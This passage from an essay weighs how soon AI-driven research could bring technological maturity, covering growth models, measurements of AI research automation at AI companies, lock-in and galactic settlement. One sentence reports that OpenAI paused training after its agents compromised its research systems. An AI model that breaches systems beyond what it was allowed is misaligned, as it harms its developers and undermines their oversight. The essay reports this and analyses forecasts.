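growth rate of technology = *c* × *R*^λ ÷ *A*^β.

Here *A* is the level of technology, *R* is the amount of research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work, and β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as *A* rises. If AI systems instead do all of the research, and doubling the level of technology lets a firm run twice as much research, then *R* rises in proportion to *A* and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Growth then speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

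Automated production would add a feedback loop that does not depend on new ideas. If robots could build robots, factories and power plants without human labour, the economy would no longer be limited by population growth and could grow as fast as the machines could copy themselves.

In 2021, Karnofsky relied on two reports about long-run economic growth. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a curve with this kind of feedback to estimates of world output going back thousands of years. The curve projected explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Economists disagree about whether he used the right sort of curve, and growth has been fairly stable for two centuries, whereas the curve implies it should have accelerated. Karnofsky suggests that this stability may be a blip, but he offers the projection as a perspective on the burden of proof and advises against putting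 much weight on the dates. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year. It weighed the long acceleration against the recent stability and concluded that both explosive growth and stagnation were plausible. The two reports showed that economic history alone does not rule out explosive growth, but neither had evidence of AI doing a substantial part of its own research.

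Later work focuses on AI research itself, where the loop could close first. Forethought, a research group in Oxford, has studied a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that progress accelerates without additional chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the outcome depends on the ratio of λ to β for software. After reviewing the available estimates, they thought the ratio was more likely than not above 1. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden guessed that full automation would probably compress more than three years of AI progress into one, but probably not more than ten, which would be very fast but still far short of a leap to technological maturity.

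A shortage of computing power might still hold the process back, since AI researchers learn a great deal from experiments that need it. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four AI companies. Extra researchers could make up for missing computing power in one version of their analysis, but not in another that accounted for the growing size of experiments at the frontier. The data cover too few companies to settle the question.

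Models of the whole economy disagree even more. The research organization Epoch AI published one called GATE in 2025, in which investors buy computing power, more computing power automates more kinds of work, and the returns pay for further investment. In its standard runs, growth rises far above any historical rate even before machines can do every task. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti find a much smaller effect in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). In their model, machines also automate the production of both goods and ideas, but growth accelerates so slowly that by 2060 output is only 19% higher than it would have been without the acceleration.

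The difference comes largely from what Jones and Tonetti call weak links. If every product needs many tasks, and doing more of one barely makes up for doing less of another, the slowest tasks limit output. Machines might do 90% of the work at almost no cost, but output would still be limited by the 10% that people do. Weak links stop holding back output once machines can do every task, so much of the disagreement is about how soon that happens and how hard the last tasks are to automate. Jones and Tonetti calibrate their model to past automation, which is a reasonable guide as long as AI automates tasks at roughly the historical rate.

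### How much AI research machines already do

By the end of 2026 AI companies had begun to publish measurements of their own automation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company had built what it calls an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, counting eight hours of running time as a day. Before June the agents had done less work than the staff by this measure. However, running time is a poor measure of useful work, and more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

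A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), examined how often the agents finish tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. Unaided success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise can't be attributed to improved ability alone.

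Anthropic uses a different measure, an index of how far its model Claude has taken over the company's research and development. It published the index in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese news site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the degree of automation on a six-step scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and ran none of it with full autonomy.

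Having a model grade its own contribution is an obvious weakness, and the share of tasks it does doesn't translate directly into a rate of progress. The evaluation group METR therefore sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks to estimate how much faster the company was improving its models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the published figures. On a combined index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. For models from all developers together, the figure is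 1.4.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, but that share is harder to establish than the acceleration itself. Epoch AI found that scores on a similar index had already begun to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024, long before agents did much research, and it links that change to new training methods. So progress can speed up that much without agents doing much of the research. METR had explained in July that better evidence is scarce because most tests of AI research ability lack a good human comparison, and because an agent may do well on textbook problems without being able to improve an algorithm that experts have already optimized.

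The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), takes the METR assessment as a sign that AI systems could be developing their successors without human help in less than a year. He notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* more cautiously describes full self-improvement as neither present nor inevitable. The measurements are at least evidence against the old objection that AI doing AI research is pure speculation. In terms of the feedback equation, research effort at these companies has begun to depend on the quality of the technology, but the measurements do not yet show whether λ is larger than β.

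### Bottlenecks and slow adoption

Making one part of a job faster helps only as far as the other parts allow. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of the work goes *s* times as fast, the whole job goes

1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. When coding takes half of a researcher's time, making it five times as fast speeds up the whole job by a factor of only 1.7, and making it instantaneous gives a factor of 2. Thomas Kwa of METR argues along these lines that much faster coding can leave a company's total research output little changed. Researchers can spend the time they save on other work, but that helps less if they run out of good ideas to test. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a case of it at Anthropic, where Claude produced code so quickly that human reviewers became the constraint.

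People who accept that bottlenecks exist still disagree widely about their size. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses Anthropic's estimate that doubling the speed of AI progress would require a staff productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it had observed, or about 40-fold. Redwood guesses that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough. If METR is right that AI has already produced most of a twofold acceleration, Anthropic's estimate was much too high, unless its researchers already work dozens of times as fast as they used to.

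OpenAI's November survey suggests a smaller gain for individuals. According to EconoTimes, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the coding agents. A team of six with agents would then be worth as much as ten people without them, so the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical and people judge their own productivity poorly, but the answer is a useful check on the much larger figures for code and running time.

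Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat inventing AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products as separate stages, of which adoption is usually the slowest. Factories gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors, and owners took about 40 years to redesign buildings and working practices around electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays for AI, especially in work where mistakes are dangerous and where organizations must learn from experience rather than simulations. They also doubt that an AI system could replace such experience with reasoning alone.

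Adoption has been much faster than this inside the AI companies. In six months, Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it. But adoption is unusually easy for these companies because their work is digital, their staff understand the tools, and they can afford to spend thousands of dollars a day on one researcher's agents. Hospitals and mines change more slowly, and technological maturity requires progress in medicine and mining as well as in software. Even so, a 40-year delay would bring the effects of today's AI in the 2060s. Slow adoption is therefore a much stronger argument against predictions about the next decade than against the radical view, which allows the rest of the century and a little more.

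Productivity statistics show no sign of an explosion so far. Output per hour in the United States has long grown by about 2% a year on average, and an explosion would require much faster growth. In 2021 Karnofsky took the lack of any speed-up seriously, mainly as a reason to doubt forecasts of transformative AI before 2036. One would expect ordinary growth if AI were a normal technology, but also, roughly, in the early stages of an explosion, because the tasks machines can't do limit the gains until machines can do nearly all of a job. The statistics are therefore probably only weak evidence against the radical view for now. They will become stronger evidence if AI systems come to do most research and productivity growth still does not speed up.

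### From transformative AI to technological maturity

Much of this evidence concerns the arrival of *transformative AI*, which Karnofsky defines as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. He has in mind systems that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Technological maturity requires much more, so a civilization could have transformative AI in 2040 and still be far from the limits of physics in 2100. Karnofsky's own forecasts give separate probabilities to transformative AI, to a world that people no longer run, and to a stable civilization across the galaxy.

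The speed-up needed to reach technological maturity this century depends on how much is left to discover, which nobody knows. Some fields are close to their limits. Murphy notes that electric motors are already 80 to 90% efficient and that the best lamps fall short of the theoretical maximum for white light by a factor of only three. In other fields, such as self-replicating machines or the copying of a mind, engineers have barely begun. If the remaining research would take 500 years at the present pace, finishing it by 2100 would require an average speed-up of about seven times across every field that matters. If it would take 10,000 years, the speed-up would have to be about 135 times. METR's twofold acceleration, at one company and on tasks with well-defined goals, is far below both figures.

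Research also requires physical experiments. A new drug has to work in a body, and an engine meant to last a century has to survive tests that approximate a century of use. Very capable AI could learn more from each experiment, run many at once and simulate others, but some processes can only go so fast. This matters less for a software intelligence explosion, in which nearly all the experiments happen on computers, than for the technologies that galactic settlement needs.

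Industry would also have to grow explosively. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots take over and build more robots, and finally machines manufacture things at the atomic scale. They think the number of robot factories might double in about a year, and later faster. At one doubling a year, as the table above shows, energy use would match the Sun's output after 44 years. At 30% a year, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, it would take 117 years, so growth at that rate would not get there this century even if it began today. Maturity depends on what a civilization could do, so it might come well before anyone had built that much. But a civilization could hardly know that it was able to build a working replicator if it had never built one.

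The acceleration could also stop partway. The ratio of λ to β need not stay constant, and if ideas become harder to find near the limits of physics, a loop that begins by speeding up may later slow down. A war or an accident could interrupt it, or people could decide to hold it back. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. The company had already paused part of its training for two weeks that summer, after its agents compromised its research systems. When it later restricted its most capable model further, the computing power assigned to that class of models fell by 59% in a week, but staff moved about 85% of the freed computing power to other models. A lasting slowdown would have to cover more than one model or company. The radical view would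 still be roughly right if a slowdown delayed maturity from 2080 to 2130, but a delay of several centuries would make the conservative view correct.

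## If technological maturity takes 100,000 years, is our time still unusual?

The conservative view could be right even if AI never sets off an explosion. Karnofsky's mild version, a delay of about 500 years, requires only that the remaining research would take that long at the present pace and that the pace never changes. His extreme version, in which civilizations rise and fall for 100,000 years, requires something that holds research back for that whole time without ever stopping it permanently.

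### What could delay maturity for so long

Ideas might simply keep getting harder to find. If the amount of research effort stays fixed, the research equation from the last section implies that after *t* years the level of technology, compared with today's, is

*A* / *A*₀ = (1 + β *g*₀ *t*)^(1/β),

where *g*₀ is the present growth rate of technology. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the American economy imply a β of about 3. With *g*₀ at 2% a year, technology would be only 3.1 times as productive as today's after 500 years, and 18 times after 100,000. Steady growth of 2% would achieve the same eighteenfold rise in less than 150 years. Research could therefore continue without a single interruption and still take 100,000 years to get there. This depends on nobody finding a way to add researchers, which is exactly what AI that does research would provide.

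A shrinking population would slow things down even more. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Charles Jones worked out what happens if families permanently have too few children to replace themselves. Suppose the number of researchers falls by a fraction η (eta) each year, and that doubling the researchers doubles the rate of discovery. Technology then approaches a ceiling:

highest level / *A*₀ = (1 + β *g*₀ / η)^(1/β).

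If η is 1% and the other numbers stay the same, the ceiling is 1.9 times today's level. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet", because living standards level off while the population shrinks towards zero. It leads to the skeptical view unless births recover. At a decline of 1% a year, eight billion people would become one person in about 2,300 years, so humanity could reach technological maturity after 100,000 years only if the decline stopped. It might well stop, since groups that keep having large families would make up a growing share of the population, provided their children also have large families.

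People might also delay technological maturity on purpose. Haqq-Misra and colleagues cite a 2022 proposal that a civilization whose growth is heading for a crash could instead curb its expansion and settle into a long equilibrium. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, recommends aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society could steer itself towards a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. One proposal for viatopia is a long period of reflection, and Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests that short periods of reflection could extend into longer ones. But for a pause to last 100,000 years, every group able to break it would have to keep to it for 20 times as long as people have had writing, and the pause would then have to end. Restraint is therefore a much better explanation for a delay of 500 years than for one of 100,000.

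### Collapse and recovery

The historian Ian Morris, who has built an index of social development going back to the ice age, told 80,000 Hours that in many times and places development stagnated or fell for centuries. Those dark ages were regional, and people elsewhere usually preserved the knowledge. One worldwide dark age could delay technological maturity by 500 years, but it would take hundreds of them to add up to 100,000 years.

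Naudé (2023), in *Melancholy Hues*, argues that a worldwide collapse is inevitable because neither greener growth nor a planned shrinking of the economy will keep human activity within the planet's limits. He also thinks that a well-managed collapse could clear away obsolete structures and prepare the ground for a new kind of growth, so it might not delay maturity for long. Predictions of this sort have a poor record, as Naudé's own examples show. Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, but deaths from famine fell from about 50 per 100,000 people per decade in the 1960s to 0.5 in the 2010s. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extrapolated from past growth that the world's population would approach infinity on November 13, 2026, but the population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

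In 2026 Haqq-Misra and colleagues, with Celia Blanco as lead author, simulated collapse and recovery in their ten scenarios for the next 1,000 years. Each simulated civilization's technology rises by a fixed amount every year, and its resources fall by a fixed amount. It collapses when the resources run out or when a random disaster strikes. A collapse destroys part of the technology and begins a dormant period of up to about a century. The civilization then regains a fraction of its original resources and starts again. The researchers ran each scenario 200 times with slightly different inputs. Three scenarios avoided collapse in most or all runs, while the other seven collapsed in every run. The table shows six of the ten.

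| Scenario | Kind of society | Average number of collapses | Share of the time active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Age | Stable and egalitarian, with abundant resources | 0 | 100% |
| Transhumanism | Post-biological and highly technological | None in about two-thirds of runs | 99% |
| Deus Ex Machina | Aggressive technological expansion | 1.5 | 91% |
| Ouroboros | Repeated growth and collapse | 2 | 87% |
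| Restoration | Rebuilding after an earlier collapse | 7.5 | 57% |
| Living with the Land | Simple, low-impact and short of resources | 6.6 | 38% |

The assumptions determine nearly all of these results. Golden Age cannot collapse, because its resources never fall and its risk of disaster is zero. Living with the Land starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it must collapse after 240 years. It then lies dormant for 100 years, recovers 60 units, uses them up in 24 years and collapses again. Simple arithmetic therefore gives seven collapses and 384 active years, or 38%, over 1,000 years. The researchers chose these numbers to suit each scenario's story and had no observations to base them on. Most inputs varied by only about 5% between runs, so the 200 runs test the effect of small errors in the assumptions but not large ones.

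A separate test that varied the inputs much more widely is more informative. How fast a society used up resources and what fraction it recovered after a collapse usually mattered most, and small changes near a threshold had large effects. In Ouroboros, a society that recovered 15% of its resources or less went through three cycles in 1,000 years, while one that recovered 60% went through only one. The share of technology that survived a collapse made almost no difference to these results, because technology in the simulation doesn't help societies find or save resources.

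For the conservative view, though, surviving technology matters more than anything else. Suppose Ouroboros ran on under the same rules for 100,000 years. Each recovery allows about 215 years of growth, which adds 0.32 to a level of technology that began at 1. Each collapse then destroys 40% of whatever level the society has reached. Gains and losses come into balance at a peak of

0.32 / 0.4 = 0.8,

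so this society would rise and fall indefinitely without getting back to where it started. Collapses delay maturity, rather than prevent it, only if later civilizations build on what earlier ones learned. Haqq-Misra and colleagues suggest preparing stores of essential knowledge for the survivors, along the lines of the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which holds more than a million seed samples. The survivors would have to find the stores and understand them, a problem familiar to people who design warnings for nuclear waste sites.

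The simulated civilizations also always recover from collapse, though real ones might not. If people who lost industry had an even chance of regaining it, as in Baum and colleagues' tentative sketch, the chance of recovering from all ten of ten collapses would be about 1 in 1,000. To have an even chance of recovering from 100 collapses, they would need a 99.3% chance of recovering from each one. Karnofsky's extreme version therefore requires collapses to be rare, mild or almost always reversible.

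### A century and 100,000 years on the scale of the universe

Suppose that some such history does lie ahead. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, so a delay of 100,000 years is

100,000 / 13,800,000,000 ≈ 0.000007

of its age, or seven millionths, and a century is seven billionths. On a chart 138 kilometres long, 100,000 years would take up one metre and a century one millimetre.

A delay would have to be far longer than 100,000 years to show up on a chart that fits on a screen. Human extinction could cause one that long. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill writes that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would build a civilization in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. A gap of 300 million years would cover about 30 pixels of Karnofsky's timeline.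 Even then, the galaxy would have been nearly lifeless for almost all of its past, and expansion would still begin early in the time available for it.

Karnofsky is answering people who distrust any claim that we live at a special time, so he stresses how short both 100 years and 100,000 years are. Anyone who expects expansion in 100,000 years has already accepted such a claim, and he writes that the two views are the same "in the scheme of things." His critics stress that 100,000 years is a thousand times as long as a century, so a turning point within that period need not fall in our century.

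Counting people instead of years makes the critics' point clearer. If the population stayed at eight billion and people lived to 80, about ten trillion people would be born during a delay of 100,000 years. People alive today would make up less than one in a thousand of everyone who lived before the expansion. They would still be very early compared with everyone who lived after it, but nothing would set them apart from the trillions born during the delay. Karnofsky concedes that the conservative view has less urgency for our generation.

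### What makes a period decisive

Being early does not make a period decisive. The first *Homo sapiens* lived about 300,000 years ago, and they could have ended human history by dying out, but they had hardly any other way to influence the distant future on purpose. MacAskill looks for effects that could easily have turned out otherwise, that last for a large part of civilization's existence, and that change how good we should expect the far future to be. A period is decisive if people living in it can bring about such effects, and value lock-in is the main reason to think that some period will be.

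Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman studied lock-in at length in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. They count a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. In value lock-in, that feature is the values of powerful people or machines. A locked-in world can still change a great deal. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world, the government might take many forms over the following ages, and the far future could still depend on which country had become dominant.

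No ruler has achieved anything like this. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, lists some of the reasons: rulers die, new generations replace old ones, governments cannot watch everyone, and droughts or shortages disrupt their plans. Advanced technology could remove all of these obstacles. Digital people would not have to age. A dictator who designed the next generation could choose its values, and might not need to spy on citizens who had been loyal from the start. At technological maturity, no new invention would overturn the existing order.

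AGI could also enforce a set of rules directly. In MacAskill's summary of the argument from *AGI and Lock-in*, a power that already dominates the world trains an AGI to understand a constitution and aim to uphold it. That power builds every police and military machine to obey the constitution, and stores copies of the AGI in many places. Because later systems will keep learning and might drift from the original goal, someone periodically reloads an original copy to check them.

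Copying is a strong defence against accidents. Suppose there are ten copies, each with a 1% chance of destruction in any year, and someone replaces the lost ones every year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 10⁻²⁰, or about 1 in 100 billion over a billion years. But copying does not help against a mistake that every copy shares, or against an enemy who attacks all of them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that institutions built on AGI could pursue almost any fixed goal for at least millions of years.

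Lock-in might begin well before anyone has such technology. Suppose a world government can secure its power for ten years, uses that time to secure the next 20 years, and uses those to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". After 27 such steps, the government would have lasted more than a billion years. However, if each step had a 95% chance of success, the chance of completing all 27 would be only 25%. If the risk of failure began at 5% and halved with every step, the chance would be about 90%. The government therefore stays in power only if its security grows faster than its problems accumulate. Technology might make that possible, but no regime has managed it yet.

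### The case for and against lasting influence

MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that events in our lifetimes will have effects of this kind. He cites Metaculus, a forecasting site, which put the chance of AGI at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He also expects an intelligence explosion to give one country or alliance a decisive lead, and points out that people in power have usually tried to stay in power. He expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future will be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. That would still leave about two-thirds to be settled in later centuries. He also assumes a good chance of AGI and explosive progress soon, so someone who holds the conservative view has much less reason to accept his estimate.

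The standard objection is that the effects of our actions "wash out" over long periods, as they nearly always have. Forethought replies that a roulette ball is unpredictable while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot. The comparison shows that change can stop, but not that history is a process that settles. MacAskill himself says the strongest argument against trying to improve the far future, as opposed to ensuring there is one, is that we may not be able to do much to improve it.

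Competition is probably the most serious obstacle to lock-in. A government with complete control at home may still lose a war, since rival societies will have advanced technology too. A reply to Karnofsky on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, raised this objection. Karnofsky accepts that competition might keep the world changing, but he also sees ways competition could end. The first society with AI that automates research might gain a lead equivalent to several centuries of progress, or the major powers might divide up the galaxy by treaty. Settlements around other stars might also be much easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever arrived first could keep a star system indefinitely and the initial division would matter enormously.

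Karnofsky then argues that this century could be decisive even without lock-in. The galaxy might end up under governments that fix their values for good, full of hard-working and aggressive beings selected by competition, or in a state of real freedom and unpredictability. If events this century determine which outcome we get, he thinks that would be the most important development of all. But reaching 2100 without lock-in would settle very little unless people also protected their freedom somehow, because a free society without safeguards could still fall into lock-in a thousand years later. Karnofsky does not rest his whole case on this point, and calls lock-in one of the less developed parts of his series.

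### If lock-in is 100,000 years away

On the extreme conservative view, our actions can affect the lasting shape of civilization only through whatever survives until the turning point. Suppose an effect has a 99% chance of surviving each century. After five centuries the chance that it still exists is 95%, but after a thousand it is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 23,000. For an even chance of lasting that long, it would need to survive each century with a probability of 99.93%. The oldest living religions and legal traditions go back roughly 30 centuries, which is 3% of the way. A delay of 500 years would thus leave much of our influence intact, while a delay of 100,000 years would probably erase nearly all of it. The main exceptions are things that nobody can undo, such as extinction or the burning of the most accessible coal and oil.

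Karnofsky answers that even a tiny effect on the world 100,000 years from now might matter on a galactic scale. A 1-in-23,000 chance of influencing billions of settled worlds looks valuable only if we know which way the influence would go. Any law or custom that lasted that long would apply in societies we cannot picture, and it might do the opposite of what its founders wanted. Preventing extinction is easier to defend, because it keeps later choices open without requiring us to guess what they will be.

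AI might also be only one of several equally large revolutions on the way to maturity. Later ones might include copying human minds, self-replicating industry or inventions nobody has yet imagined, and any of them could overturn what people had settled before. If four more followed AI, and all five were equally likely to be the decisive one, the chance that it was AI would be one in five. The decisive revolution could still fall in this century if AI speeds up research so much that the other four follow within a few decades. On the conservative view there is no such speed-up, so the later revolutions would probably come centuries or millennia apart, leaving a four-in-five chance that the decisive one comes after our time.

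## What would have to be true for humanity never to spread through the galaxy?

A delay of 100,000 years would leave a lot of time for something to prevent the expansion. For the skeptical view to be right, something must stop every attempt, whether by people or machines, for the whole of the future.

Karnofsky's possible reasons fall into five groups: expansion is impossible, nobody who could expand chooses to, settlements cannot last, humanity dies out first, or someone else prevents it.

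### Impossible, or only difficult

Physics appears to allow expansion, so the obstacle would have to lie in the engineering. Everyone who ever works on some necessary step, perhaps self-replication, would have to fail. That is possible, but being nearly certain of it would require knowing that every possible design fails, including designs nobody has thought of yet.

Writers who doubt that settlement is practical usually make a more limited claim. In *A City on Mars* (2023), the biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith describe how little anyone knows about living permanently away from Earth. Nobody has shown that people can conceive and raise healthy children in low gravity, Martian soil contains toxic salts, and unclear laws about territory in space could lead to conflict. These are good objections to building a city on Mars in the next few decades, but apart from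 the legal problem, they hardly apply to self-replicating machines. The Weinersmiths also recommend doing the research first and then settling in large numbers, which fits the conservative view better than the skeptical one. Skran (2024), in *Critique of "A City on Mars" and Other Writings Opposing Space Settlement*, welcomes such books as a sign that people now take settlement seriously enough to oppose it.

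### One willing group among many

A civilization might be able to expand but never do so. The usual objection is that a single exception would be enough for expansion to happen. Sandberg, who co-wrote "Eternity in Six Hours", made this point about aliens in an email that appears in Boing Boing's *Human civilization likely alone* (2018). If the sky looks empty because intelligent beings keep quiet, then all of them must keep quiet.

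The same reasoning applies to humanity's descendants. If *N* groups are able to launch a self-replicating probe, and each independently has a chance *p* of wanting to, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

With 1,000 groups and a *p* of only 0.5%, this comes to 99.3%. Once settlers begin to leave, their preferences matter more than those of the people who stay. *Burning the cosmic commons* (Hanson, 1998) argued that a selection effect would eventually determine how settlers at the frontier behave, because the frontier fills with the descendants of those who chose to keep going.

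The formula assumes that a willing group can afford to try. In a comment on Karnofsky's essay, a reader called MichaelStJules thought high cost was the most likely reason expansion would never happen. If people refused to let AI systems go alone, the cost would rise further, because human settlers need food and oxygen. The size of a replicator mostly determines how serious this obstacle is. A small group in a rich civilization could probably afford to launch a 30-gram replicator, but perhaps not a 500-ton one.

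High costs could also make an expansion die out after it had begun. A reader's comment on Overcoming Bias borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics. If each settlement founds *R* others on average, and *R* is less than 1, then one settlement leads to an expected total of

1 / (1 − *R*)

settlements, counting itself. That is 10 if *R* is 0.9 and 100 if *R* is 0.99, in a galaxy with hundreds of billions of stars. But settlements would not all be alike. If a few had an *R* above 1 and passed on whatever made them successful, their descendants could keep spreading after the rest had stopped. Cost therefore supports the skeptical view only if it keeps *R* below 1 for every kind of settler.

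People may also have less reason to expand than writers about space tend to assume. The philosopher David Thorstad, interviewed on Pierson and Gibert's podcast in *David Thorstad* (2025), criticized population forecasts that assume a region will fill with as many people as it could support. Families in rich countries have fewer children than poorer families, and in most of the wealthiest countries they have too few to replace the population. This is a good reason to doubt that crowding will push people into space. It is a weaker reason to doubt expansion by machines that copy themselves, since their numbers don't depend on people wanting children.

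Governments might also want resources from other stars without wanting anyone to live there. *Governments might prefer bringing resources back* suggests sending machines to collect them. A few mining expeditions would still count as the skeptical outcome, but permanent machine bases around many of the galaxy's stars would be a galaxy-scale civilization.

### A ban that lasts

If one government can forbid launches, the number of groups that want to go matters much less, because those groups no longer decide independently. Overcoming Bias' *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* gives a reason for such a ban. Colonies are hard to control across interstellar distances, and one that escapes control and expands aggressively could undo all the restraint of the others. A world government that valued its regulations might therefore prohibit interstellar colonization beyond some manageable limit. It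 would have to do so early, while all the launch sites were still within its reach.

Some people already want to ban interstellar travel. JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that it should wait until people have worked out how to govern a galaxy. The essay cites a Metaculus forecast that gave a 25% chance of an interstellar mission by 2116 and a 50% chance by 2248, so a government would have some time to prepare.

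The political scientist Daniel Deudney makes a broader case against settlement in *Dark Skies* (2020). According to The Space Review, he uses geopolitics, the study of how states compete for territory, to conclude that settling space threatens humanity's existence and belongs in the same category as nuclear war. He expects a settled solar system to be "like the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs." Rendall (2024) objects in *Space settlement and the time of perils* that great distances would make war between settlements difficult and often pointless. People often do dangerous things, so even if Deudney is right, his argument is only indirect evidence that settlement will not happen. He would also accept a delay of several centuries while humanity improved its habits, and such a delay leads to the conservative view.

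A permanent ban would have to last as long as anyone could break it. If humanity has another 200,000 years, roughly what a typical mammal species would have left, the ban must survive 2,000 centuries. It would have an even chance of lasting that long only if its risk of failing stayed below 0.035% per century. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (JordanStone, 2026) offers Antarctica as an example of restraint, because countries that once expected to mine and divide it have kept it mostly for science and wildlife. But the Antarctic Treaty has been in force only since 1961, and many countries run permanent stations there, so it does not keep people away.

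A ban that lasted for thousands of centuries would be a kind of value lock-in. The people who imposed it would have determined the galaxy's future by keeping it empty, so their time would have been decisive. Better methods of control might remove the reason for a ban. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes putting superintelligent surveillance on every probe. A government that trusted such a system could let settlers leave without giving up its authority over them.

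### Settlements that do not last

Suppose settlers reach many stars. Individual settlements might still fail, but the network ends only if something destroys nearly all of it at once or permanently stops settlers from founding new settlements.

JordanStone lists dangers that might do this. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. Another is a self-replicating weapon that hunts down civilizations. Spreading out protects people from asteroids and most wars, but not from a disaster that any one settlement could start and nobody could stop. For such a disaster, a larger civilization is more dangerous, because more people are in a position to cause it. With 100 billion settled systems, a civilization that lasted a billion years would go through

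10¹¹ systems × 10⁷ centuries = 10¹⁸

system-centuries. To have an even chance of surviving, it would need to keep the risk from each system below about 1 in 10¹⁸ per century.

The calculation is right, but nobody knows whether a disaster of this kind is possible. In the 2026 essay, JordanStone gives a 20 to 70% chance, "depending on the day", that such risks are real and could destroy a galactic civilization. In the comments on the 2025 essay, Lukas Finnveden pointed out that something can be consistent with physics and still be beyond any technology. Nobody could build a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, for example, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms of matter. Vacuum decay might likewise be possible in principle but impossible to trigger. Another commenter expected AI monitors to travel with the settlers and enforce the law.

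This route would also do little to make our own time ordinary. If a civilization filled the galaxy for 100 million years and then destroyed itself, we would still be living just before an extraordinary event.

### Dying out first

Extinction could stop humanity from spreading without any agreement among future people or any undiscovered physics. If humanity faces a constant risk *r* of dying out each century, its chance of lasting *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The table shows how this chance falls the longer humanity waits to spread.

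| Risk per century | Chance of lasting 1 century | 5 centuries | 1,000 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 99.95% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 37% |
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 0.004% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | about 1 in 10⁹⁷ |

If the risk of extinction stayed at 1% per century, extinction would be all but certain within 100,000 years. The same risk would lower the chance of an expansion beginning a century from now by only 1%. Extinction risk is therefore a much stronger argument against the extreme conservative view than against the radical view.

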